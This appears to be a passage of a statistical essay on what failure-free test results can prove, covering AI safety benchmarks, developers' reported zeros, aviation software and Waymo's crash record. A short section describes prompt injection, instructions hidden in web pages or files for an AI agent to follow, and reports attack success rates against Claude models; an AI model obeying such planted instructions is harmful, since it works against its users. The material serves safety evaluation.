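The bound is about 3/n, which can be calculated without taking a root. This approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small. For 520 prompts, it gives 0.58%. Even for 20 prompts, it gives 15%, close to the exact 13.9%. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand popularised this "rule of three" among doctors in a 1983 article, "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch et al., 1995) applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured major blood vessel. Depending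 on the series, the upper bound on that risk ranged from 0.4% to 12%.

The 95% describes the method. If p is above 0.57%, a tester has less than a 5% chance of getting a clean result and so publishing a bound that is too low. This doesn't mean that p has a 95% probability of being below 0.57%. That probability would depend on what one believed about the model before the test.

### Unsafe models that pass

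A model that fails too often can easily produce a clean result. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calls the chance of this the false-certification probability. It equals (1 − p)^n, where p is a failure rate considered unacceptable and n is the number of trials. The table gives this probability for three values of p, along with the upper bound on the failure rate after a clean result.

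| Prompts | Upper bound | Chance of a clean result if p = 1% | If p = 0.1% | If p = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.19% | 8.1% | 77.9% | 97.5% |
| 313 | 0.95% | 4.3% | 73.1% | 96.9% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 0.5% | 59.4% | 94.9% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | Under 0.01% | 12.2% | 81.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% | 36.8% |

StrongREJECT, the set that Angell and colleagues used, has 313 prompts. A model that fails once in 1,000 runs would pass it nearly three times out of four, and would pass AdvBench more often than not. To keep the chance of passing such a model below 5%, a tester needs about 3,000 prompts, and to keep it below 1%, about 4,600. For a model that fails once in 100 runs, 299 prompts are enough to keep that chance below 5%.

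The false-certification probability of 59.4% is the chance that an unsafe model with p = 0.1% passes, not the share of passing models that are unsafe. That share also depends on how common unsafe models are. Suppose one model in ten has p = 0.1% and the others never fail. Out of 1,000 models, about 59 of the 100 unsafe ones would pass the 520 prompts, along with all 900 safe ones, so about 6% of the models that passed would be unsafe.

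### How far one result shifts the odds

Kaur also asks how much a result should change someone's mind about two particular failure rates. One hypothesis is that the model fails at rate p, and the other is that it fails at a lower rate rp. Kaur mostly sets r to one half, because safety reports most often claim a 50% improvement. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result at the higher rate divided by its probability at the lower rate. Multiplying the earlier odds by this ratio gives the new odds. For n independent prompts, the ratio is

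[(1 − p)/(1 − rp)]^n after a clean result, and (1/r) × [(1 − p)/(1 − rp)]^(n−1) after exactly one failure.

Suppose someone thinks a model is equally likely to have a failure rate of 0.1% or 0.05%. The chance of no failures on 520 prompts is 59.4% at the higher rate and 77.1% at the lower, a ratio of 0.77. A clean result therefore lowers the probability of the higher rate from 50% to 44%. One failure would have a ratio of 1.54 and raise the probability to 61%, so neither result is strong evidence for either rate. The table shows how the odds of the higher rate change for other pairs of rates.

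| Failure rates compared | After no failures in 520 | After one failure in 520 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | Divided by 13.7 | Divided by 6.8 |
| 0.5% and 0.25% | Divided by 3.7 | Divided by 1.8 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | Divided by 1.3 | Multiplied by 1.5 |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | Divided by 1.03 | Multiplied by 1.9 |

As failures become rarer, a clean result approaches no evidence at all, while a single failure approaches a doubling of the odds. On a logarithmic scale, a clean result lowers the odds by about np(1 − r), and one failure changes them by ln(1/r) − np(1 − r). The two are the same size when

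p = ln(1/r) / (2n(1 − r)).

With 520 prompts and r of one half, a clean result and a single failure carry equal evidence when the failure rate is 0.133%, or one in 750. Below that rate a single failure carries more evidence, and above it a clean result does. Kaur concludes that at a 1% failure rate a clean AdvBench run carries 1.4 times the evidence of one failure. That is correct but easy to misread, because in the first row of the table both results favour the lower rate. A model that fails 1% of the time should fail about five times in 520, so a single failure is surprisingly few. Kaur notes that one failure begins to favour the lower rate at 0.27%, twice the rate at which the two results carry equal evidence. A single confirmed failure still shows that the model can produce the output, so it shouldn't reassure someone who had hoped the model never would.

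### The rate below which a benchmark is too small

The formula can also be turned round to plan a test. For a clean result to divide the odds of the higher rate by F, the tester needs about

n = ln F / (p(1 − r)) prompts.

Kaur links F to how bad a mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the two hypotheses start out equally likely, the odds have to fall by a factor of 100 before release makes sense. That takes 915 prompts when comparing 1% with 0.5%, 9,204 when comparing 0.1% with 0.05%, and 92,097 when comparing 0.01% with 0.005%.

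The number of prompts therefore limits which failure rates a clean result can address. Kaur assumes that a developer could feasibly run at most 100,000 independent prompts. A clean result on that many prompts cannot halve the odds of the higher rate if p is below about 0.0014%, or one in 72,000. Kaur argues that for failures rarer than this, developers should stop building larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence. Kaur does not say that any particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, is that rare, because nobody has good estimates.

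The limit depends heavily on the number of runs and the rate used for comparison. Angell and colleagues collected 3.13 million answers from each of their models, far more than 100,000, although the answers came from only 313 requests. And if a failure rate of 0.001% is compared with zero instead of with half that rate, about 69,000 clean runs would halve its odds, which is within Kaur's budget. Whatever the choices, a failure that is ten times rarer takes about ten times as many clean runs to rule out.

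Testers can avoid this scaling if they find a test that unsafe models are much more likely to fail than acceptable ones. Kaur's example is a campaign in which an expert repeatedly tries to provoke a harmful answer, adapting each attempt to the last. If such campaigns succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, a single unsuccessful campaign divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. A benchmark with no failures would need about 4,400 prompts to do the same if unsafe models failed 0.1% of prompts and acceptable ones failed 0.05%. But if the expert also succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, an unsuccessful campaign divides the odds by only 1.5. These figures are invented. To get real ones, a developer would have to run the same campaign against a model already known to be unsafe, and Kaur says almost no developers report doing so.

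### Eight existing benchmarks

Kaur compared eight widely used test sets with these requirements. Seven have at least the 299 prompts needed to keep the chance of false certification below 5% when the failure rate is 1%. None has the 3,000 needed when the rate is 0.1%, and the largest has 2,100.

The sets do worse at comparing two models. Kaur simulated how often each set would detect a difference, at the usual 5% significance level, between a model that fails 1% of the time and one that fails 0.5% of the time. XSTest (250 prompts) would detect it 14.9% of the time, HarmBench (400) 18.7%, AdvBench 22.6% and SafetyBench (2,100) 59.3%. Reaching the customary 80% would take about 3,700 prompts for each model. On AdvBench, the first model would fail about five times and the second two or three times, and a gap that small often appears or disappears by chance. If the worse model failed 8% of the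 time and the other 4%, half of the eight sets would be large enough.

The audit considers only the size of each benchmark. Kaur assumed the failure rates and applied the same ones to every benchmark, so the percentages do not rank the benchmarks by quality. Two of the eight do not measure harmful answers. The 250 prompts in XSTest are harmless requests that an overcautious model might refuse, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test of knowledge about safety.

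### Starting from prior beliefs

A tester needs a prior, a distribution of belief about p before the test, to find the probability that p is below some value. Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior at each value of p by (1 − p)^n and rescales the result. With a uniform prior, which treats all values from 0 to 1 as equally likely, n clean runs give a Beta distribution with parameters 1 and n + 1. For 520 prompts, p then has a 95% probability of being below 0.57%, almost exactly the confidence bound. The chance that the next run fails is 1/(n + 2), or one in 522.

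The close match does not justify reading the confidence bound as a probability, because it depends on the uniform prior. That prior assumes a 50% chance that the model fails more than half the time, which is implausible for a model trained to refuse harmful requests. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) shows that supposedly neutral priors give very different answers when no failures have occurred. The Jeffreys prior, a common alternative that puts more weight near 0 and 1, lowers the 95% point for 520 prompts to 0.37% and the chance that the next run fails to one in 1,042.

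Winkler and colleagues prefer to use existing knowledge. In their medical example, 167 patients receive a new contrast agent for X-rays and none has a serious reaction. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%, but the old agent caused reactions in only 0.15% of patients. With a prior centred on that rate, the 95% point falls to 0.11%. An AI developer could use an earlier model's failure rate in the same way, although a change in training can make a new model differ from its predecessor more than one contrast agent differs from another.

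Upper bounds can also mislead when people use them in further calculations. The newborn daughter of one of the three statisticians was the first baby to test positive in a trial of screening for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Winkler and colleagues calculated a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder when they used the upper bound of 3/13,000 as the test's false-positive rate, and a 5.3% chance when they used their best estimate, one in 14,000. The cautious estimate of the test's error rate therefore made the disorder look less likely. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the rule of three also becomes more pessimistic when people combine several bounds. If 520 prompts cover ten kinds of harm equally, the bound for each kind is 5.6%, and the average of the ten is about ten times the 0.57% for the whole set.

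None of these priors gives any weight to the possibility that p is exactly zero. In 1932 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane worked out what happens if one does. Etz and Wagenmakers (2015), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test*, recount the derivation. Suppose p = 0 has a prior probability of k, and the remaining probability is spread evenly from 0 to 1. A model with p = 0 always gives a clean result, while the average chance over the other values is 1/(n + 1). After n clean runs, the probability that p = 0 is therefore

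(n + 1)k / (nk + 1).

If k is 50%, 520 clean runs raise it to 99.8%, and the chance that the next run fails drops to about one in 270,000, compared with one in 522 under the plain uniform prior. Even if k is only 1%, the same runs raise it to 84%.

Nearly all of this confidence comes from comparing p = 0 with an alternative in which the failure probability could be anything up to 100%. Such a model would almost certainly have failed at least once in 520 runs. If k is 50% but the remaining probability is spread only between 0 and 1%, the same clean result raises the probability of p = 0 to 84%. If it is spread between 0 and 0.1%, the figure is 56%, only slightly above the initial 50%. So the benchmark can distinguish a perfect model from a bad one, but provides little evidence about whether a model is perfect or merely good. A language model that samples from its whole vocabulary cannot have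 p exactly equal to zero, though k could stand for the belief that p is too small to matter.

### When the prompts are not separate trials

The 0.57% bound requires independent runs, but the prompts don't have to be equally dangerous. If the tester draws each prompt separately at random and uses it once, the bound holds even for system B from the first section, which always fails in a few contexts and never in others. Runs are not independent when prompts come in families, such as many requests written from one template, because a model that refuses one member will probably refuse the rest.

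Suppose the 520 prompts form 52 families of ten, and results within a family have a correlation of 0.1. The usual correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the family size and ρ the correlation. Here that means dividing by 1.9, which gives the equivalent of about 274 independent prompts and a bound of 1.1%. Kaur treats this correction as a rough guide and prefers a beta-binomial model, in which each family has its own failure probability. That model gives a bound of about 0.8%. If the members of a family always pass or fail together, there are only 52 independent results, and the bound rises to 5.6%.

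The tester often has to decide what to count. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which describes a way of checking AI evaluations, reports a test for false alarms that found none. Counting by component gave zero out of 20, with an upper bound of 13.9%. Counting each component separately under different operating conditions gave zero out of 54, with an upper bound of 5.4%. The paper used the first figure for its formal conclusion and presented the second as descriptive. A tester who chose the unit after seeing the results could always pick the one that gave the larger sample.

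Testers who control the environment can make runs independent by design. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) is a procedure for testing control software that a customer cannot inspect. It starts every run from a new random state, draws new random disturbances and fully resets the simulator so that nothing carries over between runs.

Attempts in real use may not be independent, even if the tests were. Testers of dangerous abilities often divide a long task, such as an AI agent setting up its own servers, into steps, and test the agent several times from the start of each step. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider a task with four steps, where the agent fails all ten tests of each step. They calculate how many single-step attempts the agent could make in real use before its risk of completing the whole task could exceed 1%, at 97.5%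 confidence. The answer is at least 169 if every failure sends the agent back to the start, but only ten if the agent keeps the steps it has already completed.

A calculation shows why the two differ. Suppose the agent has a 1% chance of completing any step it tries and makes 100 attempts. If it must start again after each failure, it needs four successes in a row, and its chance of finishing is about one in a million. If it keeps its progress, it needs any four successes, and its chance is 1.8%. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also have to assume that the agent is never more likely to complete a step in real use than from the prepared starting point, whatever has happened before, and the tests cannot check this assumption.

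### Prompts unlike those in real use

A clean result bounds the failure probability p for the mix of prompts the benchmark came from. Without a further assumption, it does not bound p for another mix, because failures could be concentrated in prompts that the benchmark almost never includes. Kaur compared the wording of AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. Prompts within the benchmarks were over three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. Since most people do not ask chatbots for harmful things, a low failure rate on harmful requests may well mean an even lower one in ordinary use. The benchmarks may also resemble real attacks more closely than ordinary conversation does, but Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks to check this against.

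Failures caused by attackers are harder to rule out. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or file, hoping an AI agent will follow them. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI security, warned that a more sophisticated attacker might still defeat a model that had withstood 6,000 attempts. If those attempts were independent and of the same kind, they would put an upper bound of 0.05% on the success rate of similar attacks. The bound would not apply to a more sophisticated attack, which comes from a different distribution.

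The setting can matter as much as the attacker. According to VentureBeat, prompt injection against Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. If those runs were independent, the upper bound on the success rate would be 1.5%. Against a system that operated a graphical interface, with extended thinking on and no extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, at least one of 200 would almost certainly succeed, so some targets must have been much harder to attack than others.

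### How the tester scores and counts the runs

Counting borderline answers as failures raises p, and Kaur points out that this can make a rare problem common enough for a benchmark to measure. But the tester must keep the scoring rule fixed. If a tester reads the one flagged answer and then decides that it was not harmful, the bound for zero failures does not apply unless they would have judged any other answer in the same way.

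Missed failures weaken the bound too. If the grader overlooks a share m of harmful answers, a clean result bounds only the failures that the grader would catch, so the tester has to divide the bound by 1 − m. A bound of 0.57% becomes 0.64% if m is 10%, and 1.15% if m is 50%.

Some runs never reach the grader. *Rollout Cards* (2026), which includes an audit of 50 public repositories of evaluation code, lists seven ways such code can silently drop failed runs from the total. If 100 of 520 requests time out and the software leaves them out, the true n is 420 and the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.71%, which applies only to the kinds of request that do not time out.

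### Are such benchmarks worth running?

Kaur describes a growing view that safety benchmarks are close to worthless. Critics have argued that comparisons of attack success rates between systems are rarely valid, that systems often comply with a reworded version of a request they refused, and that small test sets leave wide margins of error. Kaur accepts all three criticisms but rejects the conclusion. Finding no failures in a few hundred prompts substantially lowers the odds that a system has a failure rate of 1%, and a developer can calculate the effect before running the test. Kaur compares this with medicine, where regulators responded to drugs that had seemed safe in small trials, such as thalidomide, by demanding larger trials rather than giving up on trials.

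The reply is convincing for common failures. If an update breaks a model's safety training so that it complies with 5% of harmful requests, 520 prompts are practically certain to reveal it, and the test is small enough to repeat after every change. But finding no failures is still compatible with a failure rate of 0.57%, or 5,700 harmful answers per million such requests. The reply also does little to address the criticism about rewording, which Angell and colleagues' results with paraphrases support. Adding prompts from the same source would lower the upper bound on the failure rate but wouldn't resolve that criticism.

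### Zeros in developers' own reports

Developers often publish results of zero. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, looked for a zero or near-zero result from each of eight developers, in documents dated between January 2025 and August 2026, and selected one claim from each of seven. Three of the claims came with a count:

| Developer and model | Reported result | What one unit is | Upper bound for that unit |
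|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3-mini | 0 of 10 | One run on a single task | 25.9% |
| Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0 of 4 | A reverse-engineering task, with success measured over 30 attempts | 52.7% |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 of 13 | A hacking challenge, with 5 to 30 attempts | 20.6% |

These tests measure abilities that could be dangerous, so a model's success is the worrying outcome. The bounds in the last column come from the exact formula and treat the units as independent random draws. The claims from Amazon, xAI, Meta and Microsoft had no denominator, and Singh found no suitable document from Mistral. Singh chose the earliest qualifying document for each developer, preferring ones with a count, so the audit does not show how common such zeros are. Developers may have given the missing numbers elsewhere.

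The meaning of zero successes depends on the number of attempts per task. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet made exactly 30 attempts at each of its four tasks, all 120 attempts were unsuccessful. The upper bound on its average chance of success per attempt on those tasks is then 2.5%. The upper bound on the share of similar tasks it could solve within 30 attempts is much higher, at 52.7%, because the test included only four tasks. The 2.5% figure is of little use to someone worried about a hacker with time to try many targets.

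Anthropic's 2023 report on Claude 2 counted failures by prompt rather than by answer, so readers can't calculate the exact failure rate per answer. According to Kaur, the company sampled five answers to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts had produced an answer more harmful than a standard refusal. Each of those four prompts could have produced between one and five such answers, so the rate could be anywhere from 0.24% to 1.2% of all answers. Kaur reviewed nine model reports from 2023 to 2025 and found only one result with both an exact number of failures and an exact total.

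Rounding can hide failures. The Microsoft claim in Singh's audit comes from the *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025), which reports, in whole percentages, that 0% of Phi-4-Mini's answers and 1% of GPT-4o-mini's contained self-harm content. If Microsoft rounded to the nearest percent, any rate below 0.5% would appear as 0%. On a 520-prompt benchmark, a reported 0% could therefore mean zero, one or two failures. Two failures would give an upper bound of 1.2%, about twice the bound for zero failures. The difference between a reported 0% and 1% could be a single answer.

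The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports an attack success rate of 0% for Claude Opus 5 across 129 scenarios, with two extra layers of protection switched on. If these are treated as 129 independent results, the upper bound on the true success rate is 2.3%. Without the extra protection, the rate was 3.7%, which does not match any whole number of scenarios out of 129 (four would be 3.1% and five 3.9%). If both tests used the same scenarios, the percentages must be based on something else, perhaps individual attempts, but the article does not say how many there were.

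Anthropic did publish such numbers for Claude Opus 4.5. Its automated attacker had 100 attempts in each test environment, and each rate in the company's chart is based on about 2,200 to 3,200 attempts. The lowest rate was 1.4%. If it had been zero in 2,200 independent attempts, the upper bound would have been 0.14%. But the attacker adapted as it went, and Kaur would count the 100 attempts in one environment as a single trial. The 2,200 attempts would then be 22 trials, and zero successes would leave an upper bound of 13% on the share of environments in which the attacker succeeds within 100 attempts.

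## Aircraft software and driverless cars

Aircraft engineers ran into the limits of failure-free test results decades before people began testing chatbots. The best-known safety target for computers on civil airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation (10^−9 per hour). Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that this target is reasonable because, even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft carries many critical systems.

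### Testing for a million years

Unlike a language model, flight software doesn't choose its output at random. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA note that a program is simply right or wrong on each input. But a flight supplies inputs in an unpredictable sequence, so failures appear random. Such software resembles system B in the first section, whose failures depend only on the context.

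Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. They calculated that testers would wait, on average, 1.14 million years to see one failure with one copy running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. Even if no failures occur, showing at 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 10^−9 per hour takes three billion hours of testing by the rule of three, or 34 years with 10,000 copies.

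Running the tests faster than real time helps only if the system receives inputs rarely. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives one input a month would need about 16 days of testing to reach its first expected failure. A flight controller receives ten or more inputs a second, so it would need over a million years.

### Even odds of another equal period

Littlewood and Strigini asked what a failure-free test says about the time that follows it. Suppose failures arrive at a constant but unknown rate λ per hour. The chance of getting through a test of t₀ hours without a failure is then e^(−λt₀). To represent someone with no prior knowledge, they treat every value of λ as equally likely before the test. Bayes' theorem then gives λ a probability density of t₀e^(−λt₀) after the test. For any particular λ, the chance of surviving another t hours is e^(−λt). Averaging this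 over the density gives

P(no failure in the next t hours) = ∫ e^(−λt) t₀e^(−λt₀) dλ = t₀/(t₀ + t),

where the integral runs over all λ from zero upwards. When t equals t₀, the answer is one half. A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has even odds of running for another 1,000, but only about a 0.1% chance of running for another million. To have a 90% chance of surviving the next 100 million hours, it would first need 900 million hours without a failure.

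Littlewood and Strigini admit that this prior is rather unrealistic, since engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. But a short test adds little to what they know. In one example, an engineer wants to conclude, after 1,000 failure-free hours, that a system has a 50% chance of lasting a million more. With the prior in the example, the engineer must have put the chance of lasting a million hours at 45.8% before the test.

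### Backup versions and repairs

Hardware engineers reach very low failure rates by combining components that fail independently. Software engineers can try the same approach by having separate teams write three versions of a program and using the majority output. If each version fails on one execution in a million, and the failures are independent, two or more will fail on about three executions in a trillion.

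Real versions do not fail independently. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so if one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too. Suppose each version has a chance q of failing on a given input, and the versions' failures on that input are independent. The chance that two versions both fail on a random input is

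E[q²] = p² + Var(q).

The joint failure rate therefore cannot be lower than the variation between inputs, Var(q) in the first section. If every version fails on the same inputs, as in system B, the joint rate is p, so the backup is useless.

Testers cannot easily rule out that versions of a program tend to fail together. Butler and Finelli imagine two versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in ten million hours, a thousand times as often as they would if their failures were independent. A century of testing would have only about an 8% chance of showing even one joint failure.

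Finding and repairing faults gets harder as a program improves, because the frequent faults show up first and the rarer ones remain. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli reanalysed, removing six faults from a program cut its failure rate from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1%. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to meet their target for a flight controller, and the last of those faults would take 340,000 years to find.

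Aviation authorities responded by not requiring a numerical demonstration for software. Their software standard in the early 1990s, DO-178, gave guidance on good development practice but set no limit on the probability of software errors, on the grounds that no available method could support one. According to *Design for Validation*, Brian Perry, a senior official at the British authority that certified the Airbus A320, admitted that it could not check the aircraft's software "to a fully verifiable level". British nuclear regulators instead used their guidelines to tell designers never to assume that safety software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, which pushed designers towards adding separate protection.

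### 275 million miles without a death

Driverless cars face a less demanding target, because human drivers are much less reliable than airliners. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report from the research institute RAND, calculated how far the cars would have to drive to show that they were no more deadly. In 2013, US traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles. With miles in place of prompts, the formula from the previous section gives the number of miles n without a death that would rule out a higher rate at 95% confidence:

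(1 − 1.09 × 10^−8)^n = 0.05, which gives n ≈ 3.00/(1.09 × 10^−8) ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles. Google's test fleet had driven 1.3 million miles by 2015. The 275 million miles are enough only if nobody dies. With one death, the same confidence requires 435 million miles, and with two, 578 million.

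Demonstrating a modest improvement requires far more driving. The last column of the table gives the distance that a fleet 20% better than human drivers would need to drive for an 80% chance of showing that it is better.

| Outcome | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without one to match humans | Miles to detect a 20% improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
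| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

A larger improvement is much easier to detect. If driverless cars caused 80% fewer deaths than human drivers, 578 million miles of driving would give about an 87% chance of showing that their death rate is lower.

### What Waymo's record settles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. The company compares its crashes with police records of human driving, adjusted for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. By its figures, its cars had 82% fewer crashes with any reported injury, 82% fewer in which an airbag deployed, and 95% fewer that seriously injured or killed someone.

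These differences are too large to be chance. Waymo's percentages imply about three crashes with serious injuries or deaths, where human drivers would have had about 58. Three crashes are compatible with an expected number of up to 7.8 (at 95% confidence), so the human figure would have to be more than seven times too high for the advantage to disappear. Waymo adjusts the human figures for all injury crashes to allow for the estimated 32% that are not reported to the police, but not those for serious injuries or airbag deployments. Any human crashes missing from those figures would make Waymo's cars look worse by comparison.

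Some outside research also supports this. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, examined about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles. Driverless-car companies have to report even very minor contacts, so the researchers first picked out the crashes that a human driver would probably have reported to the police. They found 64, and their conclusion is the title of IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*.

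Results for single cities are less certain. The table, calculated from Waymo's published rates, shows crashes with serious injuries or deaths. The last column gives the chance that drivers with the human crash rate would have had so few of these crashes.

| City | Miles (millions) | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Chance of so few |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco area | 82.4 | 33 | 2 | Under 0.001% |
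| Phoenix | 92.1 | 9.5 | 1 | 0.08% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 10 | 0 | 0.004% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 3.6 | 0 | 3% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 1.9 | 0 | 15% |

Waymo reports a 100% reduction in Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. This is strong evidence in Los Angeles, but in Atlanta ordinary drivers would have matched it about one time in seven. In an earlier report, from September 2025, Waymo (2025) recorded no crashes of any kind in Atlanta, but it had driven too few miles there for the result to be informative, so it made no comparison with human drivers.

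The evidence on some kinds of crash is also still uncertain. Waymo's cars had 12 crashes between vehicles at intersections in which an airbag deployed, against an expected 241. For head-on crashes the numbers were nine and 13, a difference that could easily be chance.

Deaths are still too rare to compare. Although 271.3 million miles is almost exactly Kalra and Paddock's distance, traffic with the 2013 death rate would have killed only about three people over that distance. Waymo groups deaths with serious injuries and reports three such crashes. The upper bound on its death rate would be 1.10 per 100 million miles if none was fatal, just above the human rate of 1.09, and 2.9 if each killed one person. These comparisons are rough because the national death rate includes motorcycles and freeways, whereas Waymo's human benchmarks cover passenger vehicles on other roads.

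### New software and old miles

All these calculations treat the miles as tests of one system. Strigini, quoted in Jones's *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), points out that Kalra and Paddock's argument assumes that the system and the way people use it stay the same. In practice, both change. According to Axios' *What Waymo's future in Austin may look like* (2026), Waymo expanded its Austin service from 40 to 130 square miles in about a year, while using its own data to find and fix safety problems. Its published crash rates are therefore averages over past software and routes, and they do not put an upper bound on the crash rate of the version now on the road.

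An update meant to improve safety can introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no limit to how much worse it might make a system. Suppose an update has a 1% chance of introducing a fault that kills someone every million miles. Even if the old software never killed anyone, the expected death rate just after the update would be one per 100 million miles, close to the human rate. Three million miles without a death would then reduce the chance that the fault is present from 1% to 0.05%. A fault that killed someone every 100 million miles would take 100 times as long to rule out, but would do a hundredth of the harm per mile.

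The earlier miles are therefore still of some use as evidence, depending on how confident the engineers are that the update did no damage. The engineers cannot get that confidence from the earlier miles, because the old software drove them. Anyone who disregards those miles has to start again from zero. At the pace Kalra and Paddock assumed, a fleet of 3,000 cars would need five months to drive another 275 million miles, and each update in that time would raise the same problem.

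### Counting injuries instead of deaths

The quickest way to get more evidence is to count events that happen more often. Human drivers injure about 70 people for each one they kill, so comparing injuries takes about a seventieth of the miles needed to compare deaths. But drawing conclusions about deaths from injuries requires assuming that the software has the same ratio of deaths to injuries as human drivers.

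Waymo's data show that such ratios can change. About 6% of the injury crashes expected from human drivers involve a serious injury or death, compared with under 2% of Waymo's. Its cars also avoid some kinds of crash much better than others, with 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections but only 48% fewer rear-end ones. Estimating serious crashes from the 82% fall in all injury crashes would have underestimated the improvement. Another company's cars could just as well have few minor crashes and an unusual number of deadly ones.

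### Using what engineers already believe

Evidence from before the test can also replace some of the miles, but using it requires a prior, and a convenient prior can produce almost any answer. Conservative Bayesian inference limits this problem by using the worst prior consistent with the few beliefs the assessor states.

Suppose a car's death rate must not exceed the human rate, r. From design reviews and earlier products, an assessor has confidence θ that the true rate is at most r/10. The least favourable prior puts probability θ at exactly r/10, where a clean record is least likely for a car that good. It puts the remaining 1 − θ just above r, where an unacceptable car is most likely to pass. After n miles without a death, the probability that the car is acceptable is at least

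θe^(−nr/10) / [θe^(−nr/10) + (1 − θ)e^(−nr)].

If θ is 90%, this reaches 95% after 76 million miles, little more than a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's distance. If θ is 50%, it takes 300 million miles, and if θ is 10%, 524 million. The method is stricter than Haldane's calculation in the previous section because a clean record has to distinguish a good car from one that only just misses the requirement.

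The saving depends entirely on θ, which someone has to justify. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method whose products have all met their reliability target so far. With the uniform prior from the previous section, ten such successes would give the next product a 92% chance of meeting its target. That would be enough here, but it assumes the new product is similar to the old ones and that all ten really met the target. In a 2011 review, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, they complained that engineers still had little hard evidence of how much recommended practices improved the chances of success. They also argued that good practice is better evidence that software has no faults than that its failure rate is below a particular number.

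### Simulating dangerous situations

Simulators can run far more tests than a fleet of cars, and the tester can choose difficult situations instead of waiting for them. *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, from DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, describes one procedure. The tester trains a statistical model on early simulations to estimate where safe behaviour turns into failure. The tester then runs extra simulations in that region, along with some ordinary ones, and weights each result to correct for how often such a situation would occur in reality. In simulations of a car's cruise control and of a small drone, the procedure gave tighter upper bounds on the failure probability than ordinary random sampling.

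A tighter bound can still be wrong if the simulator leaves out the conditions that cause failures, or if the tester misjudges how common those conditions are. Littlewood and Strigini anticipated this problem in their 2011 review. They wrote that faster computers had made very long simulated tests possible, but that doubts about the test equipment and the program that decides whether each run passed then mattered more than the number of runs.

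### Proving part of a program correct

A mathematical proof can cover every input in a region, so only the inputs outside that region need testing. Ray and Thakkar (2026), in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, calculated how much testing this could save. A tester needs about three billion executions without a failure to show by random sampling alone that a program fails on at most 10^−9 of its inputs.

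Now suppose someone proves that the program is correct on all inputs except those in a region that receives a share w of real use. If the program fails on a share p_R of the inputs in that region, its overall failure probability is w × p_R. The tester can sample only from that region, and needs n_R clean executions there, where

w × 3/n_R ≤ 10^−9, so n_R ≥ 3w × 10^9.

Three million executions are enough if w is one in 1,000, and 3,000 are enough if w is one in a million. If w is at most 10^−9, the tester needs none. Ray and Thakkar illustrate the idea with a safety monitor that can fail only on inputs of 50 or more. A single automated proof covers the smaller inputs, which make up 99.4% of use, so each test in the remaining region counts as about 176 ordinary tests.

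The target is 10^−9 per execution, which is much easier to meet than 10^−9 per hour. A flight controller that runs ten times a second executes 36,000 times an hour, so it would take about 10^14 executions to show by sampling alone that it meets the hourly target.

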